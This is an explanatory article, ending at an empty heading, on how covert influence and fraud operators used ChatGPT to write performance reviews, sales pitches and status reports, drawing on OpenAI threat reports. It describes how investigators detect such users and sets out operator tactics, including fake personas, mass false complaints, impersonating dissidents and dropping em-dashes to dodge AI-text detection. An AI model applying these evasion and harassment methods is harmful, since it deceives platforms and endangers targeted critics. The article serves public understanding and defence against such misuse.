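# How influence and fraud operators use chatbots to write their internal reports and plans

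## How an AI company comes to see operators' internal documents

In the first half of 2025, someone helping to run a covert campaign, probably from China, on TikTok and X asked ChatGPT to write a performance review of the campaign. OpenAI could read the review because it runs ChatGPT, and its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) made the case public that June.

The user had treated ChatGPT as office software. Other operators, meaning people who run covert political campaigns or frauds, do the same when they ask chatbots for status reports, sales pitches, staffing instructions and plans. Operators write these internal documents for colleagues, superiors, contractors or clients and never intend the public or a victim to see them, but the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, does.

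An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. The posts themselves are often unremarkable. In a recording of an OpenAI Forum event (OpenAI, 2026), Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's intelligence and investigations team, gave the classic example of a Russian "troll farm" in St Petersburg, where a couple of hundred people ran social media accounts posing as Americans. Most of their posts were opinions about which candidate was better, and a real American could have written them honestly. Nimmo's colleague Albert Zhang, who works on misuse from China, said that China's leader, Xi Jinping, is welcome to say he dislikes American data centres, but that saying so through a fake account posing as an American would be an influence operation.

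In the North Korean IT-worker scheme, operators defraud employers by inventing job applicants, often with American identities and work histories at well-known companies, and applying for remote programming jobs. When an employer hires one of these applicants and ships a laptop, someone in the United States receives it, and the real worker logs in to it from elsewhere. In the version OpenAI described in June 2025, a core group seemed to run the scheme and hire contractors to handle the applications and hardware. OpenAI could not establish anyone's nationality, but said the behaviour matched schemes that others had publicly tied to North Korea.

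### Why covert operations produce paperwork

An operation with contractors on one continent and people minding laptops on another needs job adverts, instructions and records of who is owed money. Large frauds are organised much like call centres. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a romance scam, very likely in Cambodia, with a "Lead Generation" department, a "Reception Team" and a "Supervisor Team". The supervisors spoke Chinese and the staff Indonesian, so they used ChatGPT to translate. They also used it to produce daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to that victim and a "kill" value, the sum the scammers hoped to extract at the end. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a scam centre in Myanmar that used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and announcements, allocate desks and dormitory places, and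 manage its accounts. Some of its workers also asked ChatGPT about the criminal penalties for online scamming.

Influence operations have managers, and some have customers. A Russian network that OpenAI calls "Stop News" looked like the work of a marketing company because the same accounts produced both articles for fake news sites and adverts for unlicensed online gambling. A firm like that has to win clients and then show them what it did for their money. Operators who are state employees answer to superiors who have to justify their budgets.

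### From a suspicious account to a published case

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published threat reports on the misuse it has found and the users it has banned. The reports had covered more than 40 networks by October 2025 and 61 operations by June 2026. Most case studies use the same four headings. "Actor" covers who the operators seem to be and how sure the company is of that. "Behavior" covers what they did and where. "Completions" (the industry's term for a model's outputs) covers what ChatGPT wrote for them, and "Impact" estimates how much effect the operation had. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), which covers two campaigns from the People's Republic of China, uses the heading "platform operations" instead of "completions". For one of the campaigns, that section is based entirely on the operators' internal documents.

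A single request seldom raises enough suspicion to start a case. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests outright, but a request for a tweet praising a candidate looks the same whether it comes from a voter or a foreign police officer, and Nimmo thinks banning all political tweets would be overkill. Investigators therefore look for patterns across an account: the language of the prompts, the time zone, the topics, and what users reveal about themselves. One worker in the Cambodian romance scam, for example, gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking for tax advice. The operators of a 2026 campaign against American data centres wrote to ChatGPT in Chinese, during Beijing office hours, and asked for comments in the voices of ordinary Americans.

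Investigators use software for the first search. Nimmo recalled that searching for anything resembling a known Chinese network used to return something like 99 percent false positives. Investigators now describe the rough pattern to AI agents, programs that can work through a long task on their own, and the agents search for matches. Zhang has an agent sort through data overnight, and it turns up about five possible cases by morning.

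Other cases start with a tip. In late 2024, OpenAI found a new romance-scam centre in Cambodia and shared what it knew with Meta, which owns Facebook and WhatsApp. Meta took down far more than OpenAI had sent it, publicly credited the lead, and sent back identifying details that led OpenAI to more scam centres. OpenAI came across another Cambodian operation by chance, when it sent its opening text message to an OpenAI investigator.

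Then the investigators read the prompts and outputs and work out which accounts belong together. Some operations look like a dozen people in a room, each with a ChatGPT account. One that OpenAI reported in October 2024 used a single connection to the company's API, which lets other software call the model. It gave the model one personality after another and had each reply to tweets, for what looked like hundreds of social media accounts. Nimmo pointed out that the volume made the operation easy to detect and that it depended on one point of access. After OpenAI banned it, the operation went offline for about ten weeks. In the IT-worker case, investigators could tell the core group from the contractors because the core group asked for recruitment adverts, while the contractors drafted messages asking about their pay.

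Nimmo said that investigators must also try to disprove their own theory by testing whether the suspect is a real person with real opinions who wants help with the wording. They present the evidence to colleagues and need internal approval before acting, and they abandon some cases halfway. All the checks Nimmo described are internal, so readers of a threat report take its attributions partly on trust.

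Investigators find part of the evidence outside the company, by searching the public web for text that ChatGPT produced. In one Russian case, an operator asked for a handful of tweets about Ukraine, and the team found that all of them had gone up on X within about half a day. The same prompt produced the most viewed tweet, which was posted by an account with 800,000 followers and got 155,000 views, and the least viewed, which was posted by an account with 800 followers and got 57. Zhang also had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, use Chinese-language sources to compile a background report on the company behind the data-centre campaign. Open-source matching is this kind of search applied to the claims in an internal document.

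Banning accounts rarely ends an operation. OpenAI believes that the operators of a comment campaign in the Philippines tried several times to return, and big scam centres tend to restart with a few habits changed. Providers therefore also share their findings with other companies and publish them. Operators who use a chatbot at every stage of their work give the provider more to share. In the IT-worker scheme, OpenAI could pass on something about each step, from the résumé to the remote laptop. Nimmo gave two reasons for publishing. First, exposure makes it much harder to run an operation that depends on secrecy. Second, when the series began in early 2024, people were speculating freely about how criminals and propagandists might use AI, with very little information about how they actually used it.

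### Posts, technical requests and internal documents

An operator's chat history can contain text meant for the public, requests for technical help, and internal documents. The chats from the campaign against American data centres included all three. The operators asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips for the public that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. They asked for code to automate logins across several platforms, and for help turning lists of usernames into worksheets. They also had ChatGPT write and polish their work reports, and uploaded a separate report on how to influence public opinion.

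The posts gave investigators a message and something to search for, but anyone on X could have seen them. Technical requests reveal an operator's tools but are often ambiguous. OpenAI puts translating a text, modifying code and building a website in a "gray zone", where innocent and malicious users ask for the same thing. The work reports explained what the posts and the code were for. One described how to build believable Facebook personas from everyday-life content, how to combine ordinary posting with paid adverts, and why the team needed backup accounts in case the platform detected the operation. According to Zhang, the reports also suggested that the operators' employer, a private Chinese technology company, was probably working for provincial governments, which the operators' comments about electricity prices could not have revealed.

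Internal documents can also describe work done without the chatbot. Someone may use ChatGPT only to tidy up a monthly report that covers posts written by hand or with another company's model, on platforms the provider can't see. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, argued in the company's February 2026 newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* that people who judge Chinese operations by likes and retweets are missing the point. Baker proposed measuring "institutional capacity" instead, which in practice means staff, teams and routine.

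Documents of this kind are less reliable than posts, though. Investigators can check whether a tweet appeared on X, but a status report is an employee's account of their own work. The romance scammers' documents implied that they were targeting hundreds of people at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either figure.

### The Breakout Scale

To rate how far an influence operation has spread, OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020, before joining the company, for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Researchers who expose an operation seldom have reliable information on what it was meant to achieve. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, therefore proposed to count only what an outsider can observe from the moment a post goes up. The six categories are:

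1. The operation spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or in several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It leaves social media altogether, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

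One of OpenAI's June 2026 cases was a network that attacked American tariffs and spread false stories about stolen ChatGPT data. OpenAI put it in Category One. Nimmo contrasted it with a Russian operation that invented a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen and got articles under that name into mainstream newspapers in sub-Saharan Africa. Category Four describes that kind of spread.

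The Breakout Scale can be applied without finding out whether the audience changed its behaviour, which Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents as a strength but which is also a limit. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) argues that the scale suits operations that want to go viral and fits badly where wide exposure was never the aim. Anthropic, the provider of the chatbot Claude, had said much the same in April 2025, after it caught a business that ran fake personas for paying clients and worked by building relationships inside communities. The scale doesn't measure effort either. An employee with two accounts and a department of three hundred people both score One if their posts never spread beyond one community on X. Internal documents are often the only evidence of the difference in effort.

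### Who may read the chats

An AI company can find operators' internal documents this way only if it can read what its customers type. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, reserves the company's right to prevent fraud and misuse by "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The company may share personal data, including details of how someone used ChatGPT, with government authorities and "industry peers" if it decides "in our sole discretion" that the user broke its rules or the law. It may also keep the data of banned accounts. The 18 May version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has the same clauses. Neither policy covers what business customers send through products such as the API, where separate contracts apply, although OpenAI did ban an API customer over the Cambodian romance scam.

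OpenAI's rules are stricter for government requests for chats than for disclosures it makes on its own initiative. Under the request rules it has applied since 1 January, American police need a warrant or its equivalent to get the content of conversations, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and the company normally notifies the user first (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI finds something itself and wants to share it, the much looser wording of its privacy policy applies. The company has added a threshold for violence. *Our commitment to community safety* commits OpenAI to notifying police of an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. Propaganda and job fraud would rarely meet that test, but OpenAI still shared its findings on the IT-worker scheme with authorities.

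Many users dislike this monitoring. Noor Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism in August 2025, described the anger when OpenAI disclosed, deep in a long blog post about mental health, that it scanned conversations, sent some to human reviewers and might refer threats of serious physical harm to the police. The objection is also fair when OpenAI is looking for influence and fraud operators. To find this tiny minority, it has to scan everybody else, including people who use ChatGPT for very private matters, and it alone decides what looks suspicious.

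Six months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had failed to report a user to the police. In June 2025 its automated system had flagged the account of a person who, according to police, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the chats. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O’Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible and would now report the same account.

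OpenAI has mostly answered its privacy critics with a plan. In OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), a public letter against a court demand for 20 million conversations, its security chief Dane Stuckey set a long-term goal of client-side encryption, which would scramble messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious misuse, such as threats to life or cybersecurity threats, might reach a small team of vetted reviewers. It is hard to see how OpenAI could keep producing its current kind of threat report under this system, because a clerk's summary of last month's fake comments doesn't threaten anyone's life and looks like ordinary office work until someone reads it with the rest of the account's history. The August 2026 policy still lets the company monitor everything.

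## 2025: a performance review, sales pitches and a hiring workflow

Each of the three threat reports OpenAI published in 2025 described operators who used ChatGPT for office work. Investigators could compare some of the operators' claims about themselves with social media accounts, but they had no independent evidence for the rest, especially the claims about customers.

### February: a brochure for a surveillance tool

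OpenAI released the first report on 21 February. It covered a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably in China, that the company named "Peer Review". The users wrote their prompts in Chinese during mainland office hours, and more than one person seems to have used one of the accounts. They had ChatGPT write what read like sales pitches for a social media monitoring program called the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant".

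The users claimed that the program collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. They also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that the results went to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in countries including the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom.

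OpenAI could not verify any of this, but some evidence suggests that the program existed. Someone used a separate account in the cluster to debug code for it. Users also asked ChatGPT to translate screenshots announcing protests in Western cities for the rights of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from north-west China. The program was supposed to find that kind of material. No comparable evidence supports the claims about embassies and agents, and a vendor has an obvious motive for making them.

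The code mostly called a version of Llama, an open-weights model from Meta that anyone can download and run on their own machines without Meta seeing how they use it. OpenAI saw the pitch and part of the code but never saw the program run, and it doesn't know whether anyone used it.

The account that debugged the code also produced an end-of-year performance review, so the one OpenAI described in June was not its first. The author claimed to have written phishing emails for unnamed clients in China. Such emails trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. OpenAI saw no sign that the author had used AI for the emails, and seems to know about them only because the author listed them as an achievement.

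### June: "Sneer Review" and its performance review

The June performance review is better evidence because investigators could watch the campaign it described. OpenAI called that campaign "Sneer Review" after its attacks on Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. The operators had ChatGPT write dozens of hostile comments about the game in Chinese. They then had it write a long article claiming the game had met a widespread backlash, and posted the article on a forum.

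The operators staged most of their conversations by posting a comment from a "main" account, often created for that single post, and replying from other accounts. They carelessly had an account with a Korean name comment in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names comment in English. They both praised and criticised the closure of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. They also posted a TikTok video about an invented sex scandal involving Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan. OpenAI counted 220 comments that the network had generated for the video, and TikTok displayed 199, so the network probably wrote most of the visible discussion.

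The same accounts produced two internal documents. One was an essay, in the style of an official police document, about self-discipline in China's public security organisations and how their members could live up to Xi Jinping's ideas about the rule of law. The other, the performance review, described in detail how the operators had established and run the campaign, including timelines, the platforms they targeted and account maintenance tasks such as logging in to each account and checking its activity. OpenAI found that the network's behaviour on social media "closely mirrored the procedures described in this review".

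The review is the best-supported internal document from 2025, but the match only covers method. OpenAI doesn't mention any results claimed in the review, and it published none of the text, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Still, the review showed that somebody was assessing this work, which investigators could not have learned from the comments alone. *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries*, an NPR story published by KPBS, said the reviews were written for the operators' bosses.

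The identity of those bosses is less clear. One user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI had no independent evidence of this. The essay suggests a different employer, since public security means the police, while the Propaganda Department is part of the Communist Party. The user might have been a contractor writing for both, or the claim may have been untrue. OpenAI said only that the operation was likely Chinese in origin.

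Anyone reporting to superiors on this campaign could have cited two TikTok videos with 25,000 likes between them, and tweets from the main account that typically got around 10,000 views each. The campaign did poorly elsewhere. Its two Facebook pages had no followers, one Reddit post got 44 upvotes, and two others were blocked or removed. One Facebook video had over 1,000 likes but no comments, which suggests that the likes were fake.

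OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category 3 on the six-step Breakout Scale, assuming the engagement on TikTok and X was authentic. That assumption was generous, because the operators had written most of the comments themselves, and OpenAI said it would lower the rating if more evidence of fake engagement emerged. The campaign was still at an early stage when OpenAI banned the accounts. According to KPBS, Ben Nimmo told reporters that this was true of most operations in the June report and that AI had not generally won them more engagement.

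### Selling the service

Two other operations in the June report wrote about themselves to sell something. The operators of "VAGue Focus", also probably Chinese, posed as journalists and consultants to collect intelligence. In one text they had ChatGPT translate, they offered $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy. In what looked like marketing material, they claimed to use machine learning and automated data collection to find influential people online, run fake social media campaigns and recruit intelligence sources. OpenAI found activity of this kind, but it amounted to nine X accounts and one website.

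The other seller was in the Philippines. OpenAI named the operation "High Five" and linked it to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company. Cabalza (2025) reported in the Philippine Daily Inquirer article *OpenAI bans PH users behind pro-gov’t drive* that the company had not answered a request for comment by publication.

The operators first had ChatGPT analyse posts about Philippine politics and suggest themes for replies. Then they had it write comments in bulk, usually of ten words or fewer, that praised President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or criticised Vice-President Sara Duterte. Finally, they used it to write pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign. OpenAI thought these were for a current client, which it did not name, and possible future ones.

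The operators said in the pitches that they had created five TikTok channels to promote the president's agenda. OpenAI found all five. They had started posting in mid-February 2025, when, Cabalza noted, campaigning for the midterm elections began. The channels posted the same videos with different captions, and dozens of accounts with zero to ten followers responded approvingly.

The claim about the channels was therefore true, but a client would have been unwise to take their audience figures at face value. The channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and views per video ranged from under 100 to over a million. The operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to inundate Facebook comment sections. They generated several hundred comments for one news post, which received about 23,000 in total. Most of the comments OpenAI found online got no replies, likes or shares, and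 none got ten or more of any of these. OpenAI rated the operation Category 2.

### A hiring scheme with two tiers

For the accounts whose activity resembled North Korean IT-worker schemes, OpenAI's investigators used résumés, recruitment adverts and messages about pay to work out how the scheme was organised. OpenAI describes no performance reviews or sales pitches from these accounts.

In February, OpenAI had described users who wrote résumés for invented applicants and made up other people to act as their referees. They also drafted posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities. After apparently being hired, they used ChatGPT to write code for the job, chat with colleagues, and think up excuses for avoiding video calls or working strange hours.

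Axios' *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT accounts linked to North Korean IT worker fraud* (2025) summarized those earlier findings as building fake identities, which understates them. But it correctly identified automation and outsourcing as the new developments in June. By then some users were running scripts that combined job descriptions, skill templates and persona profiles into tailored résumés. They also asked about building tools to track applications.

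The core operators and the contractors used ChatGPT for different tasks. Besides the recruitment adverts, the core group used it to automate the résumés, draft texts to recruit Americans who would receive laptops, and research ways to disguise a remote worker's location. The contractors used it to fill in applications and to write messages asking the core group about their personas and pay. Because they had to ask about pay, they were probably not running the scheme, though OpenAI said only that the division into two tiers was likely. OpenAI also saw some signs that people in Africa were posing as applicants.

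Independent evidence supports this division of labour. Flare and IBM X-Force's *Inside the North Korean Infiltrator Threat* draws on internal spreadsheets, slide decks and recorded interviews that the security research teams obtained without a chatbot provider. They identified four roles: recruiters, facilitators, IT workers, and collaborators who lend their identities. In the recordings, recruiters offered candidates American "profiles" to use in job applications, and some candidates were confused when asked to adopt a more American name. Some people in the lower tier OpenAI described may likewise not have known who they were working for.

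Flare and IBM X-Force also found the management paperwork missing from OpenAI's account. Timesheets recorded work to the second and ranked people by average hours. A worker might submit 300 bids for freelance jobs in a day and get about ten confirmations. Such schemes do measure performance, so either the managers OpenAI banned kept their records elsewhere or OpenAI did not publish them.

### Did using AI at every step expose the operators?

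OpenAI argued that the IT-worker operators increased their own exposure by using AI at every step, because this gave the company more to share. The argument is convincing for accounts that investigators have already found, but a case from Anthropic suggests that heavy use may not make accounts easier to find.

Anthropic (2025) described North Korean IT workers who used Claude for everything from inventing a persona to answering a code review, and who seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it. About 80 percent of their use was consistent with already holding a job. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more through private intelligence sharing, so the case supports sharing findings more than it supports the idea that heavy users expose themselves. The workers' dependence on Claude did not give them away, probably because nine-tenths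 of their activity was programming, which looks much like any other developer's work, and only a tenth was interview preparation.

The same June report from OpenAI has a stronger example from a different kind of crime, malware development. A Russian-speaking developer tried to limit exposure by using each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement, then abandoning the account. But whenever the malware crashed, the developer pasted the code and error messages into ChatGPT, so investigators could see the tools and live servers behind it. OpenAI alerted the service hosting the malware, which took it down.

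Nobody has shown a comparable result for the IT-worker scheme. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 the security company CrowdStrike counted more than 320 companies that had hired such workers in the previous twelve months, a rise of 220 percent, and attributed most of the workers' success to automation. Most of that period fell before OpenAI's June report, so the figure can't show whether sharing the findings helped. Some of the rise may also come from investigators looking harder. But until mid-2025, the operators seem to have gained more from AI than they lost through exposure.

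### October: proposals and dormitory lists

In the third report, which OpenAI published on 7 October, two users were planning surveillance systems. One, probably connected to a Chinese government entity, wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The user did not define that class further. The other user, supposedly on behalf of a government client, wanted project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, TikTok and other platforms for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content.

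Neither user asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not tell whether a government body had used either system. The proposals are weak evidence that the systems exist and better evidence of what the users expected officials to approve. One user evidently thought it reasonable to propose in writing that an ethnic group's travel be tracked. OpenAI also cautioned that this looked like individuals using ChatGPT on their own rather than adoption by whole institutions. Asked about the findings, the Chinese embassy in Washington said that it opposed "groundless attacks and slanders against China", according to KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) covered much fuller documents, from a user tied to Chinese law enforcement, when they became public in February 2026.

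Staff at the scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT for its internal administration. The resulting documents are in some ways more believable than a sales pitch, because people have little reason to exaggerate a desk plan. An investigator can infer from the dormitory allocations alone that workers lived on site. The schedules and accounts also fit OpenAI's broader finding that the scammers it banned in 2025 mostly added AI to existing routines.

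### Coming back after a ban

OpenAI believes the High Five operators tried several times to return, based on technical and behavioural signs that it did not publish. Another operation, STORM-2035, which was probably linked to Iran, lost its accounts in August 2024 and had returned by June 2025. It had previously produced material for websites, Instagram and X, but the returning operators posted only on X and seemed to keep their different tasks separate. They still made mistakes, such as posting in Spanish from an account that usually wrote in English about Scotland. OpenAI rated the new activity Category 1.

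"Stop News", the Russian network that looked like the work of a marketing company, also returned after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. It generated far fewer images with ChatGPT than before. Instead, its operators used ChatGPT to write scripts and then prompts, which they apparently fed to other companies' video models. OpenAI could therefore see the plan for a video but not how they made it.

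OpenAI also lowered its rating of the original operation from Category 3 to Category 2. It had given the higher rating largely because the network appeared to have "information partnerships" with British websites. The French government agency Viginum and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to put their content on the sites.

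Some scam centres in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, the long dashes that many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned one centre's fake investment groups, the scammers generated messages telling their targets that a competitor had falsely reported the groups.

An influence operation can also continue after a ban without returning to ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts behind a probably Chinese campaign that attacked Vietnam and the Philippine president over several months of 2025. The Philippine news site Philstar.com independently found part of the same network on X, where its accounts had kept posting after the ban.

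## February 2026: status reports from a user linked to Chinese law enforcement

On 25 February 2026, OpenAI described internal documents far more detailed than any it had written about in 2025. They came from a single ChatGPT account, whose user OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement without explaining how it made the link. The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", the user's term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. For one campaign, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, OpenAI saw both a plan and a progress report.

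### A refused plan and a finished campaign

In mid-October 2025, shortly before becoming prime minister, Takaichi criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The user then asked ChatGPT to help design a campaign to discredit her and supplied six elements for it:

1. Post negative comments about Takaichi and amplify them.
2. Attack her position on immigration, partly by sending complaints to Japanese politicians from email accounts posing as foreign residents.
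3. Stir up anger about the cost of living, using fake accounts and local internet users.
4. Accuse her of far-right leanings.
5. Direct anger at American tariffs, to distract from Japan's relations with China.
6. Spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped sending prompts for a while. At the end of October, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the same campaign. The report's five main topics corresponded to the first five elements of the plan; Inner Mongolia was no longer a main topic. The user claimed that the operators had launched a set of hashtags and asked unnamed Japanese influencers for support. The user also reported that platforms had taken down almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

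ChatGPT seems to have declined to help plan the campaign but then edited the status reports about it. OpenAI mentions no refusal of the editing requests.

### The organisation behind the reports

In one draft, the user wrote that 300 operators in their province worked on influence operations. Other updates mentioned equivalent teams in other provinces. OpenAI cautiously inferred a total of "at least hundreds" across China. The total would be more than 9,000 if each of mainland China's 31 province-level governments had 300 operators, but there is no evidence that the other teams were as large.

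According to the user, the operators worked on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and on more than 300 foreign platforms. They had thousands of accounts and made millions of posts on the Chinese networks and tens of thousands on the foreign ones. If those figures are right, most of the posting took place on networks used mainly by people in China, and the foreign campaigns that made the news were a small part of the work.

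Over time, the user mentioned more than 100 tactics and sorted them by theme, such as manipulating narratives, exploiting platforms, and putting social and psychological pressure on critics. The tactics range from common troll-farm methods, such as flooding a conversation with irrelevant posts, to much nastier ones, such as stirring up quarrels among dissidents, targeting their mental health and their families, and hacking their livestreams.

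The user also described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation, writing posts and internal documentation. In one monthly report, the user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with the Chinese language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. All three are open-weights models that the teams could have run locally, though OpenAI could not confirm that they did. It is odd that the user sent these reports to an American company when colleagues had models they could run locally for internal documentation.

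Everything known about the size of the organisation comes from this one user. CyberScoop's *Chinese group’s ChatGPT use reveals worldwide harassment campaign against critics* noted that OpenAI had evidence of only a single account. Lyngaas's CNN story, *A Chinese official’s use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation*, compared the user's use of ChatGPT to keeping a diary. The documents were probably less candid than a diary, since people write status reports for someone who will judge their work.

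### Checking the claims against the public web

OpenAI's investigators checked what they could of the status reports against open sources. The user had supplied names and phrases they could search for, whereas in the 2025 Sneer Review case they had compared a described procedure with the behaviour of known accounts.

The best of these was a Japanese hashtag, meaning "right-wing symbiont", from the Takaichi status report. OpenAI found a small number of posts using it from late October onwards on X, Blogspot and Pixiv, a site popular with Japanese artists. The hashtag accompanied memes that accused Takaichi of far-right connections or complained about American tariffs, two of the themes in the refused plan. One Pixiv account made all its posts on 27 October, and a YouTube channel was created the same day. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a more idiomatic Japanese version of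 the phrase. The YouTube channel posted one video under both versions, so the same operators had probably corrected their wording.

A clumsy phrase is useful to an investigator because few Japanese speakers would have come up with it independently. The order of events matters even more, because the user set out the themes in mid-October, before the posts appeared, and so can't simply have found somebody else's campaign online and written it up. Few of the user's other claims are this well supported.

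The user also wrote that the teams had built a website exposing sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents, to put psychological pressure on them, and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same phrase was the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation that Meta had attributed in 2023 to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The phrase is rare enough to show that the user was talking about this site. But anyone who had visited the public site could have described it, so the match is weaker evidence that the user's colleagues built it.

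One X account connects the campaign against Takaichi with the campaigns against dissidents. On 19 November 2025 it posted five tweets with the original hashtag. Its only earlier activity was nine replies in January to a tweet by Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known online as "Teacher Li". Li had quoted a study by the human-rights group Safeguard Defenders, and the replies insulted both Li and the group. The chatbot user had also described operations against both.

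For several claims, investigators found events that matched what the user described, but no distinctive phrase linking the two. The user wrote that operators had tried to harass the dissident Jie Lijian by mass-posting a fake obituary and fake photographs of a gravestone. In October 2023 the Chinese service of Voice of America, the American state broadcaster, had reported that such a rumour spread that August. OpenAI also found an X account called "Jie Lijian Funeral Committee" that had posted an obituary on 24 August 2023. The hoax did happen, but OpenAI said it could not attribute the X account to any particular operation, and the user could have read about the hoax in the news.

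The user made similar claims about Hui Bo, another critic on X. The user said operators posted abusive replies to Hui's tweets, provoked Hui into arguing back, and then filed thousands of complaints about Hui's answers. They also reportedly created dozens of imitation accounts so that people searching for Hui would find the wrong one. When OpenAI checked on 29 November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and imitations appeared in searches ahead of the real one. Nobody outside X can say whether false complaints caused the restriction. The user also claimed that operators had impersonated leading dissidents on Bluesky, a rival to X, before the dissidents could start using it. OpenAI found five fake Hui Bo accounts there, all created on 5 December 2024.

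For many of the most alarming claims, there was nothing to search for. The user wrote that operators had posed as American immigration officials and warned an unnamed dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. Another update contained a Chinese security official's description of trying to get a social media account removed by sending the platform forged American county court papers. The user also wrote that plain-clothes officers in China put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, photographed the posters, and circulated the pictures as if the public had made them.

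In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of using fake accounts to harass dissidents in the United States and of hacking into livestreams. Those accusations make such claims plausible, but they don't show that these particular incidents took place. The admissions of failure in the documents are easier to believe. The official conceded that operators had not followed through on the court forgery, and an employee trying to impress a superior would be unlikely to invent the loss of 200 accounts.

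Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, said she did "not see any basis" for the accusation, according to Savov in *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. In her reply, she did not address the hashtag or any of the other matches.

### Small audiences and serious harm

By the usual measures, the foreign campaigns failed. In one update, the user reported that their unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts, or under 0.3 percent, had received more than 300 shares or comments. This threshold is fairly high, since a post with 200 genuine comments would fall below it. But an operation with thousands of accounts can comment on its own posts, so even the posts that passed it may not have reached many real people.

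The Takaichi campaign posts that OpenAI found appeared to do worse. No video on the YouTube channel had more than four views in late November, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. Most tweets got no response at all. Platforms may have deleted other posts before investigators could count them, but nothing suggests the campaign changed many minds in Japan.

The video got far more attention after OpenAI exposed it. Two days after the report came out, Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said the situation "threatens the very foundations of democracy", according to the Washington Examiner's *China’s all-out campaign against Japan includes AI warfare, blacklists, and WWII grievances*. His comment makes more sense as a description of the organisation that produced the video than of the video itself, which had four views.

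Shares and views are a poor measure of the campaigns against dissidents. A false complaint about Hui Bo's account only has to get past a platform's moderators or software, and a man posing as an immigration officer only has to convince his target. In OpenAI's February newsletter, Sasha Baker called the abuse of complaint systems "the weaponization of platform governance". Her proposal to measure capacity makes sense for this kind of work, but the evidence of capacity depends more on the user's own claims than the rest of the account does.

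The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, become less active or given up entirely, and that platforms had removed some of their accounts. OpenAI thought people should take these claims seriously because the user also described physical and psychological harassment. It found that three of the named targets were still active on X at the end of November: Li, Hui, and a pro-Taiwan account whose owner, according to the user, had received terrorist images by direct message. They could still have been harmed. For example, Hui's account had about 11,000 followers, but anyone looking for it had to get past the imitations and then a warning screen.

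OpenAI rated the other three influence operations in the report on the Breakout Scale, but not this one. A hashtag that nobody noticed would have rated near the bottom, and the scale has no category for a forged court document.

In the *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, supporters of the dissidents welcomed the findings as confirmation of the harm that Li and others had experienced for years. They also overstated the evidence by attributing the thousands of accounts and the 300 foreign platforms to the 300 operators of a single province. OpenAI gave the account and platform figures for the special operations as a whole.

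### What the refusal and the ban achieved

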